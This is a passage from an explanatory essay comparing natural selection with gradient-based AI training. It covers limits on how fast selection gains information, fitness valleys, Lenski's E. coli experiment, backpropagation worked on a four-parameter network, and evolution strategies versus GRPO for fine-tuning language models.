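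C can't exceed the logarithm of the fittest type's relative fitness. In a stable population where each pair can have at most N offspring, this maximum is log₂(N/2), which is Worden's limit. The new ceiling is therefore Worden's limit multiplied by the population size and by k. For 10,000 individuals with at most four offspring per pair, the new ceiling is 20,000 bits per generation, compared with Worden's 1.

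The proof applies to several standard models of populations of constant size. It allows genes to interact and selection to vary over time, so it doesn't depend on the additive fitness that Worden rejects. But 20,000 bits is only an upper limit, and there may be no population that gets close to it.

How close depends mostly on how strongly selection acts on each site. Suppose a new variant appears in one member of a population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1 per cent chance of eventually spreading to everyone. A breeder can make this certain by letting only that individual reproduce, which gains log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, at a C of 6.6. This uses all 100 births in that generation to spread one variant. If the variant instead has a slight advantage, chance differences in births and deaths account for most of its spread, and selection only shifts the odds. The population can then gain up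 to 100 bits per unit of C.

One slightly favoured site contributes little, but selection can favour thousands at once, because a single death can change the frequency of every variant the animal carried. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, 40 individuals had 1,000 such sites. The better variant was present only about two-thirds of the time at each site, so each site held less than a tenth of a bit. Together the sites held 88 bits, with almost no inequality in reproduction (C averaged 0.0012).

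The team also calculated that in human-like conditions, with a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, the bound would allow 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity. They think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

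### How much since the chimpanzees?

About 300,000 generations separate living people from the ancestors they share with chimpanzees. At one bit each, selection could have added 300,000 bits, or some 40 kilobytes, about as much as 6,000 words of plain text. The other estimates give very different totals:

| Basis | Bits per generation | Total over 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane, one replacement per 300 generations at 2 bits each | 0.007 | 250 bytes |
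| Kimura | 0.29 | 11 kilobytes |
| Worden, four offspring per pair | 1 | 38 kilobytes |
| Weissman and Barton, 2 bits per replacement | 35 | 1.3 megabytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, hypothetical case | 600 | 22 megabytes |
| MacKay, genome of 10⁸ bits | up to about 10,000 | the whole genome, 12.5 megabytes |

MacKay's rate falls as good positions become common, so multiplying it by the number of generations would overstate the total. In his model, a random genome of 10⁸ bits becomes almost entirely good within a few tens of thousands of generations, a small fraction of the time since the split, so time would hardly be a constraint.

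All of the rows are estimates, not measurements. The bottom three assume a plentiful supply of beneficial mutations. In the ancient DNA from West Eurasia, directional selection explained very little of the change in variant frequencies. A total between tens of kilobytes and about a megabyte seems plausible for all human traits together, and brains would account for only part of it.

### Does slow mean inefficient?

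The dispute affects how much computation an engineer could save by simulating fewer animals. If Worden is right, a species of a billion gains no more information per generation than a species of 10,000 with equally large families. An engineer could then cut the population by a factor of 100,000 without lowering the ceiling, although good mutations would arise less often. If evolution worked close to the ceiling of Hledík and colleagues, the same cut would also reduce the information gained by a factor of 100,000, so the engineer would need just as much computation for each bit.

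Even at that higher ceiling, though, one lifetime contributes at most k × C, which is a few bits for most mammals. The same limit applies to any search whose only feedback is which variants survived and bred, including one an engineer runs on a computer. To exceed it, a search needs more detailed feedback from each test.

*Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compares natural selection with a learner designed to extract as much information as possible. The paper simulates a population of 1,000 individuals of two types, A and B, with A twice as fit. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces another at random. Starting from equal numbers, type A took on the order of 10,000 steps to take over. The learner was a program that repeatedly chose the most informative mixture of A and B, watched a single step, and updated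 its estimate of which type was fitter. It became confident after about 100 steps.

The learner had several advantages that contributed to this apparent gain of two orders of magnitude. It had only two possible situations to distinguish, and it could reset the population to any mixture. When it could only observe the population's natural course, it made about as many mistakes as guessing that the more common type was fitter. Natural selection, unlike the learner, also had to replace 500 individuals of type B one at a time, which takes at least 500 steps however clear the evidence is. Natural selection's progress was steadier, though, while the learner's confidence fluctuated a great deal. The model has no new mutations and an unchanging environment, so it covers only selection between existing variants, which may not account for most of the effort in evolution.

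More encouragingly for engineers, a low speed limit would also imply that whatever distinguishes human brains from those of other apes has a short specification, because selection could have added only a little in the time available. Worden draws this conclusion himself. The human brain grew quickly for about 2 million years. He counts this as 10,000 generations, but at 27 years each it is nearer 74,000. At one bit per generation, all of it going to the brain, selection would have added about 9 kilobytes. He estimates that animal brains accumulated up to 10 million bits of design over half a billion years, so the human addition would be under 1 per cent. He thinks we have more of the same circuits that other primates have, with very few new ones.

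This follows only if the limit is low. At 600 bits per generation, the same period would allow over 5 megabytes, and the human brain could contain a great deal of new design. The size of the genome gives a weaker but safer argument. An adult brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, and the genome's 750 megabytes are too few to list them one by one. The genome must specify rules for growing a brain and for learning, and the rest comes from development and experience. An engineer looking for an equally capable system may likewise need to find only the rules.

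A short specification can still be very hard to find. There are about 10¹² possible strings of 40 bits, and if only one works and near misses give no advantage, a blind search will have to try a large share of them. At 300 bits, there are more possible strings than atoms in the observable universe. Natural selection could find longer specifications only where the intermediate stages were useful too, and an engineer can't tell from the number of bits whether such stages exist.

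The count also leaves out information that was already in the genome. Worden describes a mole whose eyes have disappeared because one gene switches off their development. If the instructions for building an eye are still in the genome, the mole's descendants could regain working eyes in a few generations, with a change of perhaps a single bit. That bit would be useless in an animal without those instructions, and the information added during human evolution would likewise be useless without the ape brain it builds on.

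## What do constant viability, long generations and lack of foresight cost an evolutionary search?

Biologists often picture evolution using a fitness landscape, in which each possible genome is a place whose height represents its fitness. Neighbouring places differ by one mutation, so a population moves in small steps, and selection moves it uphill. The useful intermediate stages that a long specification depends on form a path that leads steadily upward. An engineer doesn't need such a path. A half-finished program can crash repeatedly before it works, a test needn't last a lifetime, and a designer can make something temporarily worse as part of a plan to improve it later.

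### Crossing a fitness valley

Suppose an improvement needs two mutations and either one alone is harmful. Biologists call this a fitness valley, because the intermediate versions are less fit than both the old design and the new one. An engineer can make both changes at once. In nature, some organism normally has to carry the first mutation and leave descendants before the second can arise in the same line.

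Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long a crossing takes when organisms reproduce without sex. If the first mutation is neutral, meaning that it makes no difference to fitness, the number of crossings per generation is about

N × μ₀ × √(μ₁ × s)

Here N is the population size, μ₀ and μ₁ are the chances per generation of the first and second mutations, and s is the advantage of having both. *Spatial Moran models I. Stochastic tunneling in the neutral case* (Durrett and Moseley, 2015) uses the simpler form N × μ₀ × √μ₁, which gives the rate at which the pair first appears. It omits s because it counts the first organism with both mutations whether or not that organism leaves descendants.

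The square root comes from the few families that last unusually long. Most families that carry a new neutral mutation die out within a few generations, but with a probability of about 1/T a family lasts T generations and grows to about T members, giving roughly T² chances for the second mutation. A family that lasts 1/√(μ₁s) generations will probably produce a successful pair of mutations, and the chance of lasting that long is about √(μ₁s).

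In a population of a million organisms, with a chance of 10⁻⁸ for each mutation and an advantage of 1 per cent, the simpler formula gives 10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, so the pair first appears after about a million generations. The full formula gives 10⁻⁷, so the pair takes hold after about 10 million. A single mutation with the same advantage would take hold after about 10,000 generations, so needing a neutral first step makes this improvement a thousand times slower.

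Both formulas hold only if the population is well above 1/√(μ₁s), here 100,000, because in a smaller one the first mutation is more likely to spread to everyone by chance before the second arises. N × μ₀ must also be well below 1, or several lucky families will be growing at once. Finally, the first mutation must be very nearly neutral, with a disadvantage below about one part in 100,000 in this example.

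When the first mutation does real harm, the rate falls to N × μ₀ × μ₁ × s/δ, where δ is that mutation's disadvantage. With a δ of 1 per cent, the example population would acquire both mutations once in 10 billion generations, a million times more slowly than it would gain a directly useful mutation. Each further harmful step of the same kind makes the wait a million times longer, while a further neutral step makes it only about 30 times longer, provided the population is well over three million.

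These figures are for one particular pair of mutations in a fixed order. If a thousand different pairs would do equally well, the wait is a thousand times shorter. No one knows how many of the steps towards the human brain involved crossing a fitness valley. If nearly all of them increased fitness, the need for constant viability accounts for very little of the 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Sex makes the crossing time harder to predict. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher, in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, found that a little recombination can shorten the crossing by up to several orders of magnitude, since it can unite two mutations that arose in different individuals. But frequent recombination also separates them again. When an animal with both mutations mates with one that has neither, many of the young inherit just one, which is harmful. In a large population with strong selection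 against the single mutants, the waiting time grows exponentially with population size, so the population effectively never acquires the pair. Recombination helped greatly in MacKay's model because every improvement there was useful by itself.

### The nerve that goes the long way round

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, is the textbook case of lock-in, where an early arrangement persists because too much else has come to depend on it. On the left side, the nerve runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the aorta (the main artery from the heart) and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe this route is several metres long, although the voice box is quite close to the brain. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a fairly direct route to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries there. As necks lengthened and the heart moved further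 from the head, the artery pulled the loop of nerve along with it. Each extra millimetre of nerve presumably did less harm than any mutation that disrupted the layout of the embryo.

In fewer than one person in a hundred, the nerve on the right side does take the short route, usually because the major artery it normally loops around has developed abnormally.

This makes a valley plausible but doesn't prove that there is one. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, raises the same doubt about vestigial features such as wisdom teeth. A valley may separate them from something better, or a small mutation that could remove them may not have spread yet. The nerve's detour may also do so little harm that selection barely acts on it.

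### Waiting for citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day since, his laboratory has moved a sample of each into fresh liquid that contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so most of the food in the flask went unused. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one population began to use the citrate after 15 years, and that none of the other eleven had done so after 30.

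Citrate use took about 31,500 generations to appear. Either the necessary mutation was extraordinarily rare, or it was a fairly ordinary one that worked only after certain others. Lenski's group had frozen samples throughout, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could restart evolution from different points and compare the results. In 2008 they reported no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. At least one enabling mutation had therefore appeared by about generation 20,000, long before there was any visible effect on citrate use.

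Leon and colleagues add that the population had to keep its potential to adapt until competition subsided. Because selection lacks foresight, it favours whichever variant grows best now, even if that variant leads away from a much larger gain. It does nothing to preserve the potential to evolve citrate use.

In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and gave the cells time to exploit it. They isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, and the first mutations appeared within as few as 12 generations. Measured in generations, that is over 1,000 times faster than in Lenski's experiment. Much of Lenski's long wait therefore came from the daily supply of glucose, which gave cells an easier way to compete. The replays still show that history mattered under Lenski's conditions. But an experimenter who wanted citrate use could get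 it by arranging the environment, without the bacteria needing any foresight.

### One evaluation per lifetime

Lenski's bacteria go through six or seven generations a day, while a human generation takes more than 20 years. Long generations slow evolution down in calendar time, which wouldn't matter much to an engineer with a fast simulator. They also require more computation, because each brain has to run for longer. At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain, 20 years come to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly twice the 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3. Natural selection gets at most a few bits of information from that lifetime, and nearly everything the brain learned is lost at death.

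Pope estimates that if a brain makes only two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that natural selection makes to the genome. What a person learns is lost at death, except for the part they pass on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of it is passed on, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

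The ratio of 1.2 billion doesn't measure how much each update contributes. A training program that takes steps half as large needs about twice as many to learn the same thing. Pope assumes that a brain's update is probably worth at least as much as a genetic one, but a genetic update pools the results of every lifetime in the population and changes the frequencies of thousands of variants at once. The ratio also describes humans, who account for very little of the evolution anchor. The animal in the earlier example, which lives for twelve days, would make about 2 million updates at the same rate, and a nematode has only a few hundred neurons to update.

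Some of the lost learning had no further use. A young elephant gains nothing from its great-grandmother's memory of where the water was in one dry year. When a lesson stays true for thousands of generations, natural selection can build it in as a fixed response. The loss that matters is of knowledge that stays useful but is too detailed or too recent for the genome to hold. For most of their history, animals had hardly any way to pass such knowledge on.

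Pope thinks AI developers already have the saving implied by the ratio, because an ordinary training run keeps its updates instead of deleting the learner after each small change to its design. New models usually start from scratch, but this wastes little because each tends to use far more computation than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only 11 per cent as much as the latest. He also cites Model Agnostic Meta Learning, a method that nests one learning process inside another and used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

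However, the savings from keeping what a network learns and from using gradients largely overlap. Someone who includes a factor of a billion for the first and a separate factor for the second is counting many of the same training steps twice.

### Peaks that are too far away

Selection can't trade a loss in fitness now for a gain later, so a population can get stuck on a low fitness peak. Kaznatcheev, a computer scientist, points out another consequence, which is that a population that never gets stuck may still not reach any peak in a feasible time.

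A population can go through far more mutations on its way to a fitness peak than the minimum needed to get there. Suppose three genes each have two variants, 0 and 1, and fitness rises at every step of the sequence 000, 100, 110, 010, 011, 111, 101, 001. The peak, 001, is one mutation away from the starting genome, but this route passes through all eight genomes and switches some genes on and off repeatedly. With n genes, a route like this has 2ⁿ − 1 steps. A population that always took the best available mutation would go straight to the peak here, so the question is whether other landscapes lack such shortcuts.

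Kaznatcheev showed that evolution can take exponentially long to reach a peak on some fitness landscapes. He used a standard model with n genes, in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and those of K other genes. When K is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is a fixed positive number. He also adapted a result about landscapes that have a single peak and none of the two-mutation valleys described above. An uphill path of at most n steps always leads to the peak, but on some of these landscapes a population that takes uphill mutations at random will almost certainly need a time that grows exponentially with the cube root of n. In 2019 he gave an example with 120 genes on which evolution would need longer than the time since the Big Bang, even if a new mutation spread through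 the whole population every second.

In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) found that even fairly simple interactions between genes can make a fitness peak slow to reach. They linked groups of eight genes in a chain, with each group interacting only with its neighbours, and the length of every uphill path from a chosen start grew exponentially with the number of genes. If the interactions instead branch like a tree, with no loops, no climb takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps for n genes, which is 7,260 steps for 120 genes.

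Unlike these results, Kaznatcheev's broader claim rests on an unproved assumption. The claim is that no evolutionary process, even one that involves sex, drift or undiscovered mechanisms, can reach a local peak efficiently on all the landscapes in his model. It assumes that FP ≠ PLS, meaning that at least one problem of finding a local peak has no algorithm whose running time stays below some fixed power of the problem's size. In January 2026 Kaznatcheev and Volgering wrote that most researchers think FP = PLS is unlikely. Later results in complexity theory that year leave the question open, and an algorithm that only beat exponential time wouldn't settle it. If the assumption is false, the broader claim would lose its support, but as *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) points out, searches that only go uphill would still fail on the hard landscapes.

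An engineer could solve the chained landscapes easily with a different sort of algorithm. Because the interactions between genes are sparse, a program that knows which genes interact can find the highest peak in polynomial time. The time it saves over a blind climb grows without limit as the number of genes increases.

Without such knowledge, an engineer is no better off than nature. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* cites a proof that, in the worst case, any search that uses only the fitness of the genomes it tests needs about 2^(n/2) × √n evaluations to find even a local peak, where n is the number of genes. With about 200 genes, that would take all 10³¹ lifetimes in the earlier estimate.

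### How often does evolution really get stuck?

All of these are worst cases. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, warn against applying Kaznatcheev's results to nature, because the models greatly simplify evolution and nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in nature or even exist there. Kaznatcheev's best evidence is that Lenski's bacteria were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, as expected if the peak were very far away. He accepts that they might instead be crossing small valleys from one nearby peak to the next.

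Real genomes can also mutate in a huge number of ways. If fitness were completely random, a genome with m neighbours (sequences one mutation away) would be fitter than all of them with probability 1/(m + 1). A gene of 1,000 bases has 3,000 neighbours, so only about one sequence in 3,000 would have no fitter neighbour. A lineage can also get round a valley by gaining a third mutation, C, then making the two changes that were harmful without it, and then losing C.

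Dead ends can be rare and still numerous, though. If one in 3,000 of all possible 1,000-base sequences is a peak, there are more than 10⁵⁹⁸ peaks, and a climbing population stops only when it reaches one. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* draws on mathematical models in which the number of local peaks grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Points that are peaks in some directions but can still be climbed in others also multiply, and are even more common. The paper concludes that evolution in such landscapes will probably end on a local peak rather than the highest one.

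Measurements so far cover tiny parts of real fitness landscapes, and their results are mixed. Srivastava and colleagues describe an early study of five mutations in a bacterial gene for antibiotic resistance. The mutations could occur in 120 different orders, but selection could follow only the 18 that were uphill at every step. In another bacterial enzyme, researchers found a very rugged landscape, but uphill paths led from the same enormous region to nearly all the high peaks. Populations may still not take the uphill paths that exist. In one set of simulations, adding variants at each position increased the number of uphill paths to the highest peak but lowered the chance of ending up there.

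Neutral mutations help as well. Many different genomes build the same molecule or body, so a population can drift among them without losing fitness until a useful mutation becomes possible. In one study that Srivastava and colleagues review, biologists took three realistic models of how genomes produce traits, assigned fitness to the traits at random, and found that uphill or level paths usually still led to the fittest trait. But drifting can take a very long time. In a model of evolving two-dimensional body shapes, 32 per cent of simulated populations were still going after a million steps, and the rest had stopped on local peaks.

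Evolution reached human intelligence in about 600 million years, so the route can't have been impossibly long, though Shulman and Bostrom's warning about luck still applies. Impossibly distant fitness peaks therefore add nothing to the evolution anchor. They limit what evolution could have found, but an engineer who wants human-level ability doesn't need to reach any peak.

Like evolution, gradient descent lacks foresight, and it can't detect a better network if the loss would have to rise before reaching it. But the intermediate networks don't have to be viable, since training can continue even if a network gets worse for a thousand steps, and a single step can change every parameter. The foresight in engineering comes from the people, and increasingly the AI models, that design the training. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could move a search away from a poor design by making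 it explore more widely for a while, even if that lowers its current score.

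## What does a gradient tell a search that survival and death do not?

The gradient gives each parameter its own direction and amount of change, so one step of gradient descent can usefully change every parameter. Natural selection gets much less information from each animal's survival or death. Suppose a hawk with sharp eyes and a poor memory starves in a hard winter. Its death removes its genes for sharp eyes along with those for poor memory, and it might have lived if the snow had melted a week earlier. The genes for sharp eyes become reliably more common only after many hawks have carried them, alongside different combinations of other genes and in different winters.

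In computer science, credit assignment means working out which parts of a system are responsible for a result. Survival is a single noisy measure of a whole organism. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes a neural network's gradient, shows which way to adjust every parameter and takes a few times as much computation as running the network once.

### Backpropagation on a network with four parameters

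For example, a network might have one input, x, two hidden units and one output, y. The hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, a₁x) and h₂ = max(0, a₂x), and the output is y = b₁h₁ + b₂h₂. The parameters start at a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = −0.5. The input is 2 and the correct output is 1.

1. Run the network forwards. This gives h₁ = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and h₂ = 1 × 2 = 2, so y = 3 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is too high by 1. The loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is here half the square of the error, or 0.5.
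2. Find the slope of the loss at the output, meaning how fast the loss rises as y rises. For this loss, the slope equals the error, 1.
3. Find the slopes for b₁ and b₂. Raising b₁ raises y by h₁ times as much, so its slope is 1 × 1 = 1. The slope for b₂ is 1 × 2 = 2.
4. Carry the slope back to the hidden units. Raising h₁ raises y by b₁ times as much, so the slope there is 1 × 3 = 3. At h₂ it is 1 × −0.5 = −0.5.
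5. Find the slopes for a₁ and a₂ by multiplying by the input. They are 3 × 2 = 6 and −0.5 × 2 = −1.
6. Move each parameter against its slope, here by 0.01 times the slope. The new values are a₁ = 0.44, a₂ = 1.01, b₁ = 2.99 and b₂ = −0.52. The output falls to 1.58 and the loss to 0.17.

Backpropagation takes little computation because each backward step multiplies a slope it already has by one local number. If 1,000 inputs fed into h₁, it would use the same slope of 3 to compute the slopes for all 1,000 of their parameters. An engineer could also find the slopes by nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the network, but that takes four extra runs here and a billion for a network with a billion parameters.

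*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) estimates that running a language model takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and that the backward pass takes another 4. Computing a full gradient therefore takes about as much work as three runs. Mathematicians have known since the early 1980s that, for any function built from differentiable steps, computing all the slopes takes at most four times as much work as computing the function (Nesterov, 2011, *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*). Computing the gradient also takes more memory, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, such as h₁ and h₂.

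### Estimating a gradient from random changes

A search without backpropagation can still estimate a gradient. It can try n random changes, each altering all the parameters slightly, record how much each one changes the score, and average the changes, giving more weight to those that scored well. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how good this estimate is for a network with d parameters.

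Random changes can be measured in units that make their typical size 1 in any one direction. If a change has a component u along the true gradient, the score changes in proportion to u. Weighting the change by its standardised score therefore makes that component u × u = u², which is never negative and averages 1, so the average of all n weighted changes moves about 1 unit along the gradient.

In each of the other d − 1 directions, the change has nothing to do with the score. Its weighted value is as likely to be positive as negative, and averaging n of them leaves a leftover of about 1/√n. By Pythagoras's theorem, the leftovers add up to a sideways movement of √((d − 1)/n). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, is then

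1/√(1 + (d − 1)/n) ≈ √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d.

For a network with a billion parameters, the formula gives:

| Random changes tested (n) | Cosine with the true gradient | Sideways movement per unit of useful movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 32,000 |
| 30 | 0.00017 | 5,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 32 |

With 30 changes, the estimate is a hundredth of a degree from perpendicular to the gradient. If luck spreads the scores ten times as widely as the changes do, the useful movement shrinks to about a tenth, and restoring the original angle takes about 100 times as many tests.

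How much progress a search loses to a poor cosine depends on the shape of the objective. Suppose the objective is a bowl with the same curvature L in every direction. A step of length s at a cosine of c to the gradient gains s × c × g − Ls²/2, where g is the steepness. The gain is largest when s is cg/L, where it equals c²g²/2L, or c² times the gain from the best step straight along the gradient. Since c² is n/d, the search needs d/n steps to match one gradient step. Each step takes n evaluations, so the search needs d evaluations in total, and a bigger population reduces only the number of steps.

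Nesterov proved a general version of this result and published it with Vladimir Spokoiny in 2017. For smooth convex problems, which are bowl-shaped but may curve differently in different directions, random gradient-free methods need at most about d times as many steps as standard gradient methods. If the function has sharp corners, a method that uses only its values may need up to d² times as many. *Finite Sample Convergence Rates of Zero-Order Stochastic Optimization Methods* shows that when function values are noisy, lacking gradients worsens the convergence rate by a factor of at most √d. With noise, the error falls only with the square root of the number of steps, so making up a factor of √d takes d times as many.

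Those are upper limits on the penalty, and they don't rule out a gradient-free method that avoids it. *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such method exists for smooth convex problems, at least at moderate accuracy. Any method that uses only function values needs at least d × S/4,096 of them in the worst case, where d is the number of parameters and S is roughly the number of steps a good gradient method needs. Because the constant is loose, the theorem guarantees a gap of only about five orders of magnitude for a billion parameters, while the bowl calculation suggests eight or nine. The penalty can also be smaller when S is larger than d, since about d²/2 values are enough to identify a quadratic bowl.

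### Selection follows a gradient too

The average traits of a population also climb a slope, as in Frank's formula. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, give the version for many traits at once:

dμ/dt = Σ∇F

Here μ is the list of average traits, ∇F is the gradient of average fitness, and Σ records how much each trait varies and which traits vary together. In one respect this process is better than plain gradient descent, because selection removes variation fastest in directions where fitness curves sharply. Over time, the population's movement therefore approaches Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature and can reach the optimum of a quadratic function in one step.

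The equation describes an infinite population that already contains the variation it needs. In a finite population, a new mutant with a 1 per cent advantage has a 99 per cent chance of dying out by luck. Otwinowski and LaMont also point out that random mutations are rarely in the directions that increase fitness.

Inherited experience could in principle let a population estimate the fitness gradient more easily. *Acceleration of Evolutionary Processes by Learning and Extended Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2021) models organisms that inherit a record of how often their ancestors chose each behaviour and shift towards the common choices. Lineages that chose badly have mostly died out, so the surviving records point along the gradient. In simulations, these organisms found the best strategy faster than ones that changed at random. The scheme needs some way to pass the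 record on, such as culture or chemical marks on DNA.

### Thirty variants and billions of parameters

The penalty also shrinks if few directions matter. The bowl in the calculation curved in every direction, so all sideways movement did harm. If it curves in only r directions and is flat in the rest, most sideways movement does no harm, and r replaces d in the number of evaluations. For a search over a billion parameters with r = 1,000, the penalty would be about a thousand.

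In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, for example, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven language models, meaning that they trained already capable models further on a particular task. The models had between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. The team used evolution strategies, a family of methods that estimates a direction from random variants as described above, and changed every parameter with a population of only 30 variants. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more variants on networks with at most a few million parameters.

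The task, Countdown, is to reach a target number with simple arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that use backpropagation, raised it by 18 and 21 points with the same number of training evaluations. On the smallest model, accuracy rose from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent with evolution strategies but never exceeded 0.5 per cent with the other two.

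Later work found the low cosine that the dimension argument predicts, although the result above seems to refute that argument. Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with both evolution strategies and GRPO, and the two methods' overall changes to the parameters had a cosine of about 0.0001. Evolution strategies moved the parameters around 90 times as far as GRPO did, and the distance matched that of a random walk to within 4 per cent. Accuracy on Countdown was still almost the same, at 75.1 per cent against 74.5, because nearly all of the extra movement was in directions that did not affect performance on the task.

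After training on four tasks in a row with evolution strategies, the model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO's had risen slightly. Evolution strategies scored higher than GRPO on a test of following instructions. Hoy and colleagues estimate that evolution strategies used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, or 11 times in longer runs that reached higher accuracy. That doesn't fit well with the earlier finding that evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many evaluations to match reinforcement learning, although the two teams used different models and settings.

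Dailey and colleagues found that for much of the training, all 30 variants were worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. Large random changes damage a well-trained model in almost any direction, but some do less damage than others, and those differences indicate which direction is better. Averaging then keeps the useful part of the changes and shrinks the rest. When the team instead moved the model only towards the best of the 30, which is closer to how people usually picture natural selection, it learned more slowly. Using more than about 30 variants added little gain per step. They calculate that for a 7-billion-parameter model, each unit of useful movement came with about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement.

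Even a population of 30 may be larger than necessary. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved capable models with a population of two. They attribute earlier failures at that size largely to standardising scores. With two variants, standardising turns any two different scores into +1 and −1, so one lucky answer moves the model as far as a real improvement would.

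These comparisons also understate the advantage of an exact gradient, because PPO and GRPO don't have an exact gradient of the reward. Backpropagation shows how to make an answer more or less likely, but the reward is a single score for the whole answer, which may run to hundreds of words. Both methods use trial and error to find which answers to encourage, so they also have a credit assignment problem.

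### Starting from nothing

Fine-tuning starts where pretraining, a very large gradient-based search, ended. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) found that in large, well-trained models, a substantial fraction of small random changes improve performance on some particular task. In small models, the fraction is negligible, and finding an improvement takes a structured method such as gradient descent. Pretraining had put the large models close to many good variants, so making many random changes, keeping the best few versions and combining their answers by vote worked about as well as PPO, GRPO or evolution strategies.

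Training this way takes much more computation when the parameters start out random. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from such a start, with six layers, each 256 units wide. Training with their largest population, 1,048,576 variants, took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training a comparable network with backpropagation. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI computation.) A population of two did far worse, even though it was trained on the same text.

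The difference in arithmetic is much larger than 180 times. Each update took at least a million runs of the network, over 20,000 times the equivalent of about 48 runs that the baseline needed for its batch of 16 text sequences. The GPU figure is probably lower because such a small batch uses the chip poorly. But the big population also reached a better score than the baseline, 3.40 bits of error per character against 3.58, so a smaller one might have been enough to match it. The networks also had different designs, and the baseline used a basic form of gradient descent. The experiment suggests that, for a small network, search without gradients takes two to four orders of magnitude more computation than gradient descent. The network must have at least several hundred thousand parameters.

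Small populations can sometimes train a network from scratch. Dailey and colleagues used a population of 16 to train a randomly initialised network of 60,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. But that task is much easier than predicting text, and the result doesn't show that a population of 16 could replace backpropagation in pretraining a large model.

### What has no gradient

Backpropagation needs every step between a parameter and the score to have a usable slope. Nesterov gives practical cases where backpropagation isn't available, such as old software that returns only a final value, or a computation whose intermediate results don't fit in memory. Sarkar and colleagues deliberately built their language model from whole-number arithmetic, which is fast to run but awkward to differentiate. An engineer choosing how many layers a network should have faces a similar problem, because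 the number of layers can't change by less than one.

The objective must also be one whose score shifts with small changes to the system. If a simulated animal scores 1 for surviving and 0 for dying, nearly every small change to its brain leaves the score unchanged, and backpropagation returns only zeros. Engineers avoid this by choosing objectives that respond to small improvements, such as predicting text, where every word gives the model a separate correction.

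A bigger complication for the comparison with evolution is that natural selection searched over the genome's rules for growing a brain, not over the brain's connections. Learning adjusts those connections during life, using far more feedback than a single result at death. Each surprise, missed catch or burnt finger can change the connections.

Some of that learning may follow something like a gradient, though neuroscientists disagree about how closely. Exact backpropagation would require error signals to travel backwards through connections that match the forward ones in strength, and it isn't clear that real neurons have these. But a brain could use a cruder rule and still do much better than trial and error, because even a rough indication of whether to strengthen or weaken each connection provides far more information than a single score.

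Engineers therefore avoid a penalty of up to a billionfold by not training a billion-parameter network through blind trial, but that factor doesn't apply to the evolution anchor. For natural selection, the relevant d is the number of heritable differences that affected how well brains grew and learned. If a million of them mattered, a gradient over genomes could have shortened the search by up to about six orders of magnitude. But nobody can compute such a gradient, because it would have to pass through the growth of a body and the events of a life. Engineers also lack a gradient for most of their network designs and learning rules, which are their equivalent of the genome, and find them by reasoning and experiment.

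## How far has evolution improved its own way of searching?

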